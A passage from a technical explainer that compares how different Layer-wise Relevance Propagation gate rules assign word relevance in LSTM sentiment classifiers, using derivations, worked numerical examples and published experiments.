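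Arras and colleagues proposed LRP-all in the Copenhagen paper. The rule gives the gate no relevance, and they argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A signal of −0.8 behind a gate of 0.9 enters the next weighted sum as −0.72. Behind a gate of 0.1 it would enter as −0.08, and the sum rule would send back a ninth as much relevance, other things being equal. The gate therefore still controls how much relevance reaches the signal. In their 2019 chapter, they add that this matches the original LSTM design, in which gates were meant to control the flow of information and not to be information themselves.

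LRP-all is the only one of the four rules that requires identifying which factor is the gate, since the other three treat the two factors alike. In an LSTM this is easy, because the gate is always the output of the function $\sigma$. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, the gate can also be one minus such an output.

LRP-prop comes from Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), who wanted to trace which source and target words shaped each hidden state of a Chinese–English translation system built from GRUs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, they gave each factor in a product of any number of factors a weight equal to its value divided by the sum of all the factors. They gave no derivation for this ratio, and they checked the results on individual translations, such as one where the system had left out a word.

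Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) needed a gate rule for reinforcement learning. Their method, *RUDDER*, trains an LSTM to predict the total reward of a game and then divides that prediction among the player's earlier actions. LRP is one way to divide it. They list LRP-half as the simplest option for a product, but they prefer a proportional rule, for which they do give a derivation.

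The derivation of the proportional rule starts at a reference point where both factors equal a small number $a$. Moving from there to the actual values $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes the product by approximately $a(x_1 - a) + a(x_2 - a)$, with one term for each factor. As $a$ goes to zero, the ratio of these terms approaches $x_1 : x_2$, which gives the proportional rule, but both terms also go to zero. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8 and $a = 0.01$, they are 0.0089 and 0.0079, while the product is 0.72. Almost all of the product comes from the interaction term $(x_1 - a)(x_2 - a)$, which the approximation leaves out. The rule therefore divides all the relevance in the ratio of two terms that together make up about 2% of the product.

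Arjona-Medina and colleagues also assume that both factors are positive, and they rescale them to between 0 and 1 before computing the ratio. An ordinary LSTM signal ranges from −1 to 1, so rescaling would treat a strongly negative signal as nearly absent. For example, a signal of −0.8 would become 0.1, and a gate of 0.9 would receive nine tenths of the relevance. A third option in the same paper applies a logarithm to the rescaled values, so that a factor close to its maximum receives nearly all the relevance. The 2019 comparisons tested the unscaled ratio.

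Arras and colleagues introduced LRP-abs in their 2019 workshop paper as a variant of LRP-prop that uses absolute values. The overview of gate rules in their chapter lists no earlier source.

### What a negative signal does to LRP-prop

LRP-prop and LRP-abs are the same rule when the signal is positive. They differ when it is negative, because the denominator of LRP-prop is then the difference between the magnitudes of the gate and the signal. For a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8, the denominator is 0.1, so the gate receives 0.9/0.1 = 9 times the product's relevance, and the signal, which carried the content, receives −8 times, with its sign reversed.

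This happens because LRP-prop divides relevance as though the network had added the two factors. In a real sum, large opposing shares at least reflect large opposing contributions. Here the network multiplied 0.9 by −0.8 and got a sizeable −0.72, so nothing cancelled in the forward pass.

Arras and colleagues stabilise LRP-prop by adding $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g+s)$ to its denominator. For LRP-abs they add a plain $\epsilon$, because its denominator cannot be negative. On the sentiment model, they needed $\epsilon = 0.2$ for LRP-prop. The table shows how this changes the shares for a gate of 0.9 and various signals.

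| Signal | LRP-prop shares (gate, signal) | With a stabiliser of 0.2 | Part of the relevance that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.42 | 89% |
| −0.4 | 1.8 and −0.8 | 1.29 and −0.57 | 71% |
| −0.8 | 9 and −8 | 3 and −2.67 | 33% |
| −0.89 | 90 and −89 | 4.29 and −4.24 | 5% |
| −0.91 | −90 and 91 | −4.29 and 4.33 | 5% |

For the signal of −0.8, the denominator rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The shares shrink to 3 and −2.67, which add up to one third, so the stabiliser absorbs two thirds of the relevance. The gate's share can no longer exceed 5, whereas at the usual epsilon of 0.001 it could reach 1,000. But the signs stay wrong, and the jump between the last two rows remains. A signal that moves from −0.89 to −0.91 hardly changes the product, yet both shares switch sign.

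The losses also compound. In a 20-word sentence, the direct route from the last hidden state back to the first word's cell input has 21 products, one with an output gate, 19 with forget gates and one with an input gate. Even if every product had a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 0.8, the mildest case in the table, only about a tenth of the relevance would remain after the stabiliser's losses.

Like the alpha-beta rule, LRP-prop depends on the arbitrary sign of a memory cell. Reversing that sign turns a signal of −0.8 into 0.8, and the gate's share drops from 9 to 0.53. The other three gate rules give the same shares for both signs.

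LRP-abs and LRP-half avoid these extremes, but they let much of the relevance leave the direct route. Under LRP-half, each of the 21 products sends half of the relevance it receives to the gate, so only $0.5^{21}$, or about one part in two million, stays with the signal all the way. The rest enters a gate at some point, where a sum rule divides it among the gate's inputs. The plain rule can divide by a sum close to zero there, which can make the relevance numerically unstable.

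### The same symbols with two definitions

Arras and colleagues use the same LRP-prop formula for the gate, $z_g / (z_g + z_s)$, in both 2019 papers, but they define the symbols differently. In the workshop paper, the product is $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$, so $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the values that the network multiplies. In the chapter, the product is $\tanh(z_s) \cdot \sigma(z_g)$, so they are the weighted sums before the squashing functions.

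A gate of 0.9 comes from a weighted sum of about 2.20, and a signal of −0.8 from one of about −1.10. With these sums, LRP-prop gives the gate and signal shares of 2 and −1, instead of the 9 and −8 it gives with the activations. LRP-abs gives them two thirds and one third, instead of 0.53 and 0.47. A half-open gate of 0.5 has a weighted sum of zero, so it would get no relevance under the chapter's definition. A nearly closed gate of 0.1 would get the same LRP-abs share as a wide-open gate of 0.9, because their weighted sums differ only in sign.

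The evidence favours the multiplied values. Ding and colleagues defined LRP-prop that way, and the Copenhagen paper states that its formulas use the values after squashing. The chapter's definition also doesn't fit the forget gate, which multiplies the old cell state directly, without first passing it through a $\tanh$, so there is no value before squashing. For both LRP-prop and LRP-abs, the two 2019 papers report the same arithmetic test results to the third decimal place. Two different definitions would be unlikely to produce this match, so both sets of numbers probably come from the same runs with one definition.

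The public code does not show which values go into the ratio for LRP-prop and LRP-abs. *LRP for LSTM*, the reference implementation for the Copenhagen paper, provides the squared gradient, Gradient × Input and that paper's own rule. Its documentation lists the two 2019 papers as follow-up work but describes no other gate rule. Anyone reproducing LRP-prop or LRP-abs should therefore state which values they used in the ratio. LRP-all and LRP-half are the same under both definitions.

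### The deep Taylor argument for LRP-all

So far, the argument for LRP-all has been based on what gates are for. In their chapter, Arras and colleagues add a mathematical argument based on deep Taylor decomposition, a framework for deriving LRP rules. The framework treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the values in the layer below, and approximates that function by a Taylor expansion around a root point, a nearby point where the function is zero. Each input's relevance is its first-order term in the expansion.

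The true relevance function of a product inside an LSTM is too complicated to analyse, so Arras and colleagues replace it with a simpler model:

$$\hat{R}_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\, \tanh(z_s)\, m_p$$

Here $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the weighted sums used to compute the gate and the signal, and $m_p$ is a constant that makes the model match the actual relevance at the observed point.

Next comes the root point. The function $\sigma$ gets close to zero but never reaches it, so the model can only be zero where $\tanh(z_s) = 0$, which means $z_s = 0$. The nearest such point keeps the gate as it is and moves only the signal, to $(z_g, 0)$. The two first-order terms there are:

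$$
\begin{aligned}
R_g &= \sigma'(z_g)\, \tanh(0)\, m_p\, (z_g - z_g) = 0\\
R_s &= \sigma(z_g)\, \tanh'(0)\, m_p\, (z_s - 0) = \sigma(z_g)\, z_s\, m_p
\end{aligned}
$$

The gate's term is zero at every root, because every root has $\tanh(z_s) = 0$. The signal therefore receives all the relevance that is passed on, as in LRP-all. Of the four gate rules, Arras and colleagues mark only LRP-all as following from deep Taylor decomposition.

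The first-order expansion used to justify LRP-all is not exact for an ordinary LSTM, as its proponents acknowledge. The signal's term contains $z_s$ where the model contains $\tanh(z_s)$, and the two differ once the $\tanh$ starts to flatten out. For a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8, with $m_p = 1$, the first-order term is 0.9 × (−1.10) = −0.99, which is 37% more than the −0.72 of relevance to be divided. At a signal of −0.99, the expansion would assign about 2.7 times the right amount. LRP-all assigns the signal exactly the −0.72. The derivation would be exact if the network used the identity function or a rectifier in place of $\tanh$.

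The simplified relevance model is also weak because it treats $m_p$ as a constant. In a recurrent network, $m_p$ depends on everything that happens after the product, including later gates that the product influenced. Arras and colleagues call the model reasonable when the rules above the product assign the product a relevance equal to its value times a factor. The plain rule does this at every step down from the output, so the model is correct at the observed point, but $m_p$ is not necessarily constant around it.

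A third issue, which they don't discuss, is that the result depends on the choice of variables. If we apply the same recipe to the multiplied values $g$ and $s$, the nearest root sets the factor with the smaller magnitude to zero, since the product $g \cdot s$ is zero when either factor is. For a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8, that factor is the signal, which still receives all the relevance. But for a gate of 0.5 and the same signal, the gate would receive it all. Expanding in the weighted sums avoids this because a sigmoid gate can never be exactly zero. This choice is defensible, though a gate of 0.001 is effectively shut.

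Arjona-Medina and colleagues also use deep Taylor decomposition to justify their proportional rule, but they expand around a point where the two factors are equal and get a different result. The framework therefore gives a unique rule only after someone has chosen the variables and the reference point. For LRP-all, those choices again rest on the idea that the gate is a setting and the signal is the content.

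### Relevance on its way back through the memory cell

Propagating relevance through the memory cell, $c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$, takes a gate rule and a sum rule at every word. Suppose the final state $c_T$ has relevance $c_T\, m$, where $m$ stands for everything between the cell and the score. The plain rule splits this between the two terms of the sum in proportion to their values, and LRP-all passes each share through its gate unchanged, so the new content of the last word gets $i_T\, \tilde{c}_T\, m$ and the old state gets $f_T\, c_{T-1}\, m$.

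The old state's relevance is again its value times a factor, which is now $f_T\, m$. Repeating the step for each earlier word gives:

$$R_{\tilde{c}_t} = \Big(\prod_{u=t+1}^{T} f_u\Big)\; i_t\, \tilde{c}_t\; m$$

The relevance of what word $t$ wrote into the cell has three factors. The amount written is $i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$, the product of all later forget gates determines how much of it remained, and $m$ is the same for every word.

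In an example cell, the first word writes 0.8. The second word has a forget gate of 0.9 and writes −0.3, so the state becomes 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42. The third word has a forget gate of 0.5 and writes 0.1, so the final state is 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.31. In units of $m$, the first word's content gets a relevance of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, the second word's gets 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15, and the third word's gets 0.10. These add up to the final state, 0.31.

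Relevance therefore fades with distance unless the forget gates stay close to 1. After 19 gates of 0.99, about 83% of the first word's contribution is left, and after 19 gates of 0.9, about 14%. With gates of 0.5, it is two millionths. Arras and colleagues observe that only the last few words get relevance in such a cell. But LRP-all doesn't introduce this decay. The forward pass shrinks each word's content by the same product, so for the content of one cell, the rule gives exactly what remains of each word's contribution at the end.

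LRP-all does not capture everything a word does to the cell. In the example, it credits the third word with the 0.10 that the word wrote. But the word also halved the memory, so its overall effect was to lower the state by 0.11, from 0.42 to 0.31. A word such as "but" could work in this way if the network had learned to drop the first clause of a review when it reads the second.

The other three rules do not correct the error. The retained memory, 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21, has positive relevance, and each rule would give the forget gate a positive share of it, with no deduction for what the gate blocked. Arjona-Medina and colleagues make a milder version of the point about LRP-all when they analyse a cell with input gates and no forgetting. They treat the input gate as a weight on the new content and warn that a network may use its gates while the gates get no relevance, which may lead to inconsistencies.

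The formula also leaves out some of the routes by which relevance reaches earlier words, because Arras and colleagues derive it for a cell whose new content depends only on the current word. In the sentiment model, $\tilde{c}_t$ also depends on the previous hidden state, so part of its relevance passes to earlier words. An early word can therefore keep some relevance even after a forget gate has erased its contribution from the cell, if that contribution influenced the content added at a later word.

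Murdoch and Szlam (2017) published a method closely related to this calculation, which Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) call cell decomposition in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. For each word, it computes how much of the state $c_t$ would remain after all later forget gates and reach the score. The word's relevance is the increase in this value over the previous word. If the final $\tanh$ were linear, the increase would be exactly the three-part product above. The two methods differ only in how they handle the $\tanh$ and in where they stop, since cell decomposition stops at the cell and assigns a word everything written at its position.

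### LRP-all as a gradient with frozen gates

Poerner and colleagues describe LRP-all as treating each gate as a weight that changes from word to word, so it needs no separate gate rule. The cell state is then a weighted sum of the old state and the new content, with the forget and input gates as weights, and the epsilon rule divides its relevance in a single step.

Taking the idea one step further shows what LRP-all computes for the whole network. With the plain rule, every neuron outside the gates still has a relevance equal to its value times a factor, $R_v = v\, m_v$. The factor changes at each operation as follows:

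- At a weighted sum, the factor of an input is the sum of the factors above it, each multiplied by its weight.
- At a gate, $R_s = R_p = g\, s\, m_p$, so the signal's factor is $m_s = g\, m_p$.
- At a $\tanh$ with input $z$ and output $a$, the relevance passes through unchanged, so $z\, m_z = a\, m_a$ and the factor is $m_z = \dfrac{\tanh(z)}{z}\, m_a$.

LRP-all with an epsilon of zero is the same as Gradient × Input on a frozen copy of the network, in which each gate $g$ and each ratio $\tanh(z)/z$ is fixed at its value for the sentence being explained. The two match because LRP-all follows the same steps that backpropagation uses to compute a derivative in the frozen copy. The frozen copy gives the sentence the same score as the original network, but that score is a linear function of the word embeddings plus a constant from the biases. Each word's relevance is its term in that linear function.

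A program can compute LRP-all by ordinary automatic differentiation if it treats the gates and the ratios as constants. The ratio approaches 1 as $z$ goes to zero, so small values of $z$ cause no trouble. The plain rule can break down in the gates, but LRP-all sends no relevance there, so it needs at most a tiny epsilon.

Ordinary Gradient × Input differs from this in two ways. It uses the slope of the $\tanh$, $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, instead of the ratio. For a signal of −0.8 the slope is 0.36 and the ratio 0.73, and for a signal of −0.99 they are 0.02 and 0.37. It therefore assigns almost no relevance to a neuron near its limit, because a small change in the input would barely move the neuron, even though its value contributes a great deal. It also includes each word's effect through the gates, since a change in a word changes the gates as well.

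Both differences appear when a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of −0.8 to give −0.72. With $m_p = 1$, LRP-all assigns the full −0.72 to the weighted sum behind the signal and nothing to the one behind the gate. Ordinary Gradient × Input assigns about −0.36 to the signal's sum and −0.16 to the gate's sum. Before rounding, these add up to about −0.51, which is 29% short of the product. The size of the shortfall depends on the gate and signal values, and for some values the total exceeds the product.

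For a rectifier, the slope and the ratio are both 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so the two methods agree on rectifier networks.

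## How do the rules rank the words of the same sentence?

The review "dull but charming" is short enough to work through by hand under every rule. The example network is constructed rather than trained, and consists of a single left-to-right LSTM with one memory cell. The score for the class "positive" is the final value of that cell. The gates and cell input read only the current word and have no biases, so any relevance that reaches them belongs to that word.

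| Word | Cell input | Input gate | Forget gate | Written to the cell | Cell state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | −0.6 | 0.8 | none | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| but | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 | −0.402 |
| charming | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.609 |

The score of 0.609 has two parts. "Charming" wrote 0.81, and the forget gate let through half of the earlier state, which is −0.201.

Under LRP-all with the plain rule, "charming" gets the 0.81 it wrote. The −0.201 goes through the forget gate to the old state without any change. That state was the sum of −0.432 (what remained of "dull") and 0.03 (what "but" wrote), so the plain rule gives −0.216 to "dull" and 0.015 to "but". The same procedure with other rules gives these results:

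| Gate rule | Sum rule | dull | but | charming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | Plain | −0.216 | 0.015 | 0.810 | 0.609 |
| LRP-half | Plain | −0.054 | −0.047 | 0.710 | 0.609 |
| LRP-abs | Plain | −0.033 | −0.056 | 0.699 | 0.609 |
| LRP-prop | Plain | −1.013 | 1.837 | −0.216 | 0.609 |
| LRP-all | Epsilon, 0.1 | −0.149 | 0.010 | 0.696 | 0.557 |
| LRP-all | Gamma, 0.25 | −0.165 | 0.014 | 0.760 | 0.609 |
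| LRP-all | Alpha 1 / beta 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| LRP-all | Alpha 2 / beta 1 | 0.609 | −1.218 | 1.218 | 0.609 |

Every row except the epsilon one adds up to the score, so we can't use conservation to choose among them. These rows include the one that makes "but" the strongest evidence of a positive review and the one that makes "dull" count as positive evidence. The epsilon rule loses relevance, shrinking the three LRP-all values but keeping their order.

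### Why the gate rules disagree

The input gate and cell input at each step belong to the same word, so it makes no difference here how a gate rule divides relevance between them. The first four rows differ only because of the two forget gates, where the rules divide relevance between the current word's gate and the memory of earlier words.

LRP-half moves half of the memory's relevance to the current word at each forget gate. Relevance passes through two forget gates to reach "dull", so "dull" keeps a quarter of its −0.216. The rest goes to "but" and "charming", and is negative because the memory's relevance was negative. "But" therefore changes sign, from 0.015 to −0.047, although the ranking of the three words stays the same.

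The negative share that "charming" receives has the wrong sign, because no gate rule accounts for what a forget gate blocks. Here the gate halved an unfavourable memory, which raised the score by 0.201, yet LRP-half subtracts 0.1 from "charming".

LRP-abs also splits the relevance between gate and memory, but in different proportions. The gates of 0.5 and 0.9 are larger than the memories they multiply (0.402 and 0.48 in absolute value), so each gate receives more than half. Only about 15% of the relevance of "dull" survives both steps, and "but" now ranks below it. This makes "but" appear to be the strongest evidence against a positive review, even though it only left most of the memory in place.

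LRP-prop reorders the words completely. At "charming", the gate of 0.5 and the memory of −0.402 add up to 0.098, so the rule multiplies the incoming relevance of −0.201 by 5.10 for the gate and by −4.10 for the memory. The gate therefore receives −1.026, which outweighs the 0.81 that "charming" wrote. The memory receives +0.825, as though the earlier words had contributed positively. At "but", the multipliers are 2.14 for the gate and −1.14 for the memory, which gives "but" a relevance of 1.837. "Dull" ends up with the right sign only because the two sign reversals cancel.

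The stabiliser that Arras and colleagues needed for LRP-prop on the real model reduces this effect but does not remove it. With 0.2 added to the denominator of every gate product, the values are −0.113 for "dull", 0.409 for "but" and 0.392 for "charming", so "but" still ranks first, narrowly. The total is 0.688, which is more than the score, because the stabiliser absorbed more negative relevance than positive.

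### Why the sum rules disagree

The final state has one positive part, from "charming", and one negative part, from the memory. The alpha 1 / beta 0 rule assigns all the relevance to the positive part, so the two earlier words receive none. A reader could not tell from this explanation that the review contains a complaint.

With alpha 2 / beta 1, the positive part gets twice the score, 1.218, and the memory gets −0.609. One step further back, the rule splits the memory's −0.609 in the same way. The only positive contribution, 0.03 from "but", receives 2 × (−0.609) = −1.218, and the negative contribution, from "dull", receives −1 × (−0.609) = 0.609. "Dull" therefore counts in favour of a positive review, because it made a negative number more negative and the rule treats pushing a total down as opposing that total, even when the total is negative.

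The sizes are also odd, because "but" added 0.03 to the cell and gets as much relevance, in absolute value, as "charming". If we swap the two groups whenever a total is negative, "dull" gets −1.218 and "but" gets 0.609. This corrects the signs, though the value for "but" is still about 40 times what it gets under LRP-all.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* recommends alpha 2 / beta 1 for its sharp, nice-looking heatmaps of images. In the example, the absolute relevances of the three words add up to 3.045 under this rule, five times the score, compared with 1.041 under LRP-all. This suggests that some of the sharpness could come from the rule inflating the numbers. Strong colours would then be a poor guide to how much a word matters.

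The rankings can also depend on the sign of a memory cell, which is arbitrary. If the same cell stored praise as a negative number and the output layer reversed it, the score would not change, but alpha 1 / beta 0 would give the full 0.609 to "dull" and nothing to "charming". Alpha 2 / beta 1 would give 2.436 to "dull", −1.218 to "but" and −0.609 to "charming". LRP-prop would divide by zero at the input gate of "charming", where 0.9 and −0.9 sum to zero. Treating the input gate and cell input of a word as one unit makes LRP-prop give exactly the LRP-abs row, which changes the value for "but" from 1.837 to −0.056.

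### Comparing the rankings with removal

The example is small enough to check each word's effect by removing it. Without "dull" the score is 0.825, so the word lowered it by 0.216. Without "but" it is 0.57, so the word raised it by 0.039. Without "charming" it is −0.402, so the word raised it by 1.011.

Replacing a word's embedding with zeros gives a slightly different answer. Because the model has no biases, the blank word has a cell input of 0 and gates of 0.5. The effects are −0.216 for "dull", −0.081 for "but" and 0.810 for "charming". "But" changes sign because its real gate kept 90% of "dull" in memory, whereas the blank's gate keeps half.

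Both versions rank the words in the same order as LRP-all, with "charming" first and "dull" last. They differ on whether "but" helped, and LRP-all gives it a score close to zero. The rankings agree partly because the gates here depend only on the current word, so removing one word does not change the gates for the others, whereas in a real LSTM it would.

### Word lists from the trained model

The published word lists and heatmaps of the sentiment model on real reviews all use LRP-all at the gates and the epsilon rule at the sums. In the Copenhagen paper, Arras and colleagues computed word relevance for "very positive" on all 2,210 test sentences, whatever their label, and sorted the words by relevance. They did the same with the squared gradient.

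| | Most relevant | Least relevant |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | funnier, charm, polished, gorgeous, excellent, screen, honest, wall, confidence, perfectly | wrong, n't, forgettable, shame, little, predictable, overblown, trying, lacking, nonsense |
| Squared gradient | broken-down, wall, execution, lackadaisical, milestone, unreality, soldier, mournfully, insight, disorienting | into, what, that, a, do, of, all, ca, in, 's |

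LRP puts words of praise at one end of its list and words of criticism at the other. The squared gradient instead separates words with a strong meaning from function words, and it ranks "broken-down" and "lackadaisical" as highly relevant to "very positive". We would expect this from a measure that can't be negative.

"Screen" and "wall" are odd entries among the LRP words. "Wall" also ranks second on the squared-gradient list, so the network itself may respond strongly to it, in which case its high LRP score is correct. The lists are also weak evidence of typical behaviour, because the paper does not explain how it handled words that occur many times. If it ranked single occurrences, one unusual sentence would be enough to put a word in the top ten.

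The paper's 21 example sentences show the same contrast between LRP and the squared gradient. With "very negative" as the target, LRP gives positive relevance to "waste", "horrible", "disaster" and "repetitive", and negative relevance to "funny", "suspenseful", "romantic" and "thrilling". The squared gradient marks "thrilling" as relevant to "very negative", along with "master" in "the master of disaster". The network misclassified the review "these are names to remember, in order to avoid them in the future" as "positive". LRP shows "remember" and "future" as evidence against the true class, which plausibly explains the mistake.

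These are good reasons to prefer LRP-all with epsilon to a squared gradient. They don't help in choosing between LRP rules, because the paper tested no other gate rule.

### Negation

In these heatmaps, the sign of a negating word's relevance depends on the words that follow it. With "very negative" as the target class, negators before criticism get negative relevance, meaning they count against that class. Examples are "n't" in "do n't waste your money" and "not" in "it's not horrible, just horribly mediocre". Negators get positive relevance before praise, such as "worth", "surprises", "funny" or "good".

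Arras and colleagues measured this in their 2019 workshop paper. They built two- and three-word phrases from word lists, kept those where the network combined the words as expected, and averaged the LRP-all relevances for the class the network predicted. In the table, "not", "very", "good" and "bad" stand for groups of similar words.

| Phrase | Predicted class | Average relevance of each word | Samples |
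|---|---|---|---|
| not good | negative | 2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| very good | very positive | 1.1, 4.5 | 347 |
| very bad | very negative | 0.8, 4.3 | 173 |
| not very good | negative | 2.74, −0.34, −2.00 | 1,745 |

In "not good", the word "not" supports the negative prediction and "good" opposes it. An intensifier's relevance has the same sign as that of the word it strengthens, but is much smaller. "Very" accounts for about a fifth of the total relevance in "very good" and a sixth in "very bad". In "not very good", "very" and "good" both oppose the prediction.

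The word relevances sum to 5.6 for "very good" but only about 0.4 for "not very good". Apart from what the biases absorb, this sum is the raw score of the predicted class. The network therefore seems to have classified the three-word phrases as negative with a weak score that was still higher than the other four classes' scores, and the word relevances alone would not show by how much.

How far these averages generalize depends on how the phrases were selected. Arras and colleagues started with the 50 words that the network scored highest for each sentiment. From published lists of 39 negations and 69 intensifiers, they kept the 8 negations and 29 intensifiers that the network classified as neutral on their own. The network classified 60% of the negated positive phrases as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. They then dropped every negation that turned fewer than 40% of its phrases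 negative, which left "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor", so the "not good" row doesn't include the word "not".

The negation average covers 213 of the 250 phrases formed from five negations and 50 positive words. The intensifier rows cover 347 of 600 phrases for "very good" and 173 of 350 for "very bad". These averages describe LRP-all relevances only for phrases whose composition the network gets right, which for intensifiers was about half, even after excluding the weaker intensifiers.

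Negated criticism is missing from the table because the network mostly ignored the negation. It classified 81% of phrases like "not bad" as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. In the heatmap of "not horrible", "not" likewise fails to change the prediction, although it gets negative relevance, as expected. The network may have learned this asymmetry from the treebank, since some kinds of negation are more common than others there and in language generally.

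LRP-all sends no relevance through the gates, so the 2.5 for a negation must come from what the negation wrote into memory or from how it changed, through the hidden state, what the next word wrote. The right-to-left LSTM reads "good" first, so it can write something different for "never" than it would have without "good". If the network also used a negation to shut a gate on the praise, the 2.5 would not include that effect. The other gate rules would give that effect some relevance, but with the sign of the memory, as happened with "charming" above.

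### Telling a bad explanation from a bad classifier

A heatmap may look wrong because of the rule or because the network misinterpreted the sentence. Arras and colleagues distinguished these causes by editing misclassified reviews. The network misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and the heatmap shows no effect of "never". When they shortened the sentence to "never engages us", the network classified it as negative, and "never" had a visible influence. They suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed the negation in the full sentence.

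Another test used "a must-see film", which the network classified as very positive. It also classified "never a must-see film" as very positive, but its prediction reflected the negation when "neither" replaced "never". The network had evidently learned some negations in some constructions. The LRP-all heatmaps agreed with the prediction in each case, so the odd heatmap for the "never" phrase accurately reflected an odd prediction.

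Murdoch and colleagues instead looked for negation by applying contextual decomposition to an LSTM they had trained themselves. They searched the treebank's training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" or "isn't very interesting". To measure the interaction between the negation and the words it negated, they subtracted the scores of both parts from the score of the whole phrase. The interactions for negated praise and negated criticism formed clearly separate groups at the outer edges of the distribution for all interactions.

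LRP has no separate term for the interaction between words. It has to distribute the whole effect of "not good" over two words, so the scores of 2.5 and −1.4 mix each word's own contribution with their interaction. Any word-by-word ranking has this limit, whichever rule produced it. Among the methods that Murdoch and colleagues compared, only leaving words out could also produce interaction scores.

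### Where in the sentence relevance falls

A rule can also favour words for their position. In the Copenhagen paper's figures, which combine the two LSTMs, most relevance fell in the second half of the sentence, except for the neutral class. Arras and colleagues also computed these figures for each LSTM separately. They divided each sentence into ten equal parts and compared the share of relevance in each.

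The left-to-right LSTM spread its relevance more smoothly over the sentence than the right-to-left one. The researchers found this surprising because nothing in the architecture distinguishes the two directions. However, the two LSTMs have separate weights, and the right-to-left one reads the verdict before the subject and an adjective before its negation, so training may have led it to store and discard words differently.

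It is hard to tell how much of any such pattern comes from the network and how much from the rule. Forget gates below 1 shrink the contribution of words that an LSTM read early, and LRP-all reflects this accurately. LRP-half and LRP-abs shift relevance further toward later words, because at each forget gate they move some of it from the memory to the word being read. In the three-word example, "charming" has 78% of the absolute relevance under LRP-all, 88% under LRP-half, 89% under LRP-abs and 7% under LRP-prop.

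In the trained model, the gates also take the previous hidden state as input, which would send some of that relevance back to earlier words. The tilt should therefore be weaker than in the example. Nobody seems to have published position curves for any gate rule other than LRP-all, so the size of the tilt is unknown.

Position also came up in a different task, answering questions about pictures of coloured shapes. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues studied a model that processes the question with a left-to-right LSTM. They applied the LRP-all and epsilon rules to the LSTM and compared the results with Gradient × Input and Occlusion. For each question in the validation set, they picked the three most relevant words, then counted which words came up most often.

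| Type of question | Gradient × Input | Occlusion | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | things, objects, the | what, number, how | what, how, many |
| Comparing shapes | object, the, thing | shape, the, object | shape, the, there |
| Asking for a colour | color, what, the | color, what, that | color, what, is |

Gradient × Input missed "shape" in the questions that compare shapes, while LRP ranked it among the top three words for 5,534 questions and Occlusion did so for 3,001. On individual questions, Gradient × Input seemed to favour the last words, while LRP could highlight "color" near the beginning. Samek and colleagues attribute this to a vanishing gradient caused by the forget gate. But the same forget gates also shrink the relevance of early words under LRP-all, so the difference more likely comes from the slope of the $\tanh$ or the gradient's extra routes through the gates.

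### Do the rules agree on real sentences?

I found no published word list or rank correlation that compares LRP rules on the same recurrent text model. The 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues comes closest, showing three gate rules side by side, but for events in a simple game rather than words.

*Order in the Court* (2021) measured agreement between entirely different explanation methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. For a bi-directional LSTM, tau averaged 0.43 between methods that don't rely on attention weights, based on 500 test texts per dataset. Without ties, this means the methods agreed on the order of about 71% of word pairs. For DistilBERT, a small transformer, the average was 0.11.

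*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a similar result for an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic. It compared the 11 most relevant words under each method, and for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both lists. Gradient-based methods were closer to one another, and the gradient and Gradient × Input shared 61% of their top words.

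Both studies show that some disagreement is normal, but we can't infer from them how much two LRP rules would disagree. A modest correlation between, say, LRP-all and LRP-half would therefore be hard to interpret without also measuring which rule better reflects the network's decisions. Correlations are even harder to interpret for short sentences. In "dull but charming", LRP-abs and LRP-all differ by only one swapped pair, yet tau is 0.33.

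For their 2019 workshop paper, Arras and colleagues adapted the released code to all four gate rules and computed word relevances on the same 1,849 test sentences, so they must have had the data to compare the rankings directly. They published how accuracy changed when they removed the top-ranked words, but not the rankings. Anyone could produce the rankings by adding the three missing gate rules to the *LRP for LSTM* code.

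## Which rule finds the words whose removal changes the prediction?

Every gate rule compared so far conserves relevance, so we can't use conservation to decide which ranking of the words is right. We can instead use a word-deletion test, in which the experimenter removes the words that a rule ranks highest, runs the network again on the rest of the sentence, and checks whether the prediction changes. If the prediction rarely changes, the rule has probably picked words that the network didn't need.

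In the constructed example "dull but charming", suppose the network predicts "positive" whenever its score is above zero. LRP-all, LRP-half and LRP-abs rank "charming" first, and deleting it takes the score from 0.609 to −0.402 and flips the prediction. LRP-prop ranks "but" first, and deleting it leaves the score at 0.57, so the prediction stays positive. Three of the four gate rules therefore pass the deletion test on this sentence, but only LRP-all passes it on the trained sentiment model.

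### How the test works

Image researchers run the same kind of test on pixels and call it pixel flipping. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) applied it to a convolutional network that classified documents. For documents the network had classified correctly, the paper deleted the most relevant words first, which should make the prediction wrong. For misclassified documents, it first deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the true class, which should raise accuracy if those words had caused the error. LRP outperformed the squared gradient in both tests.

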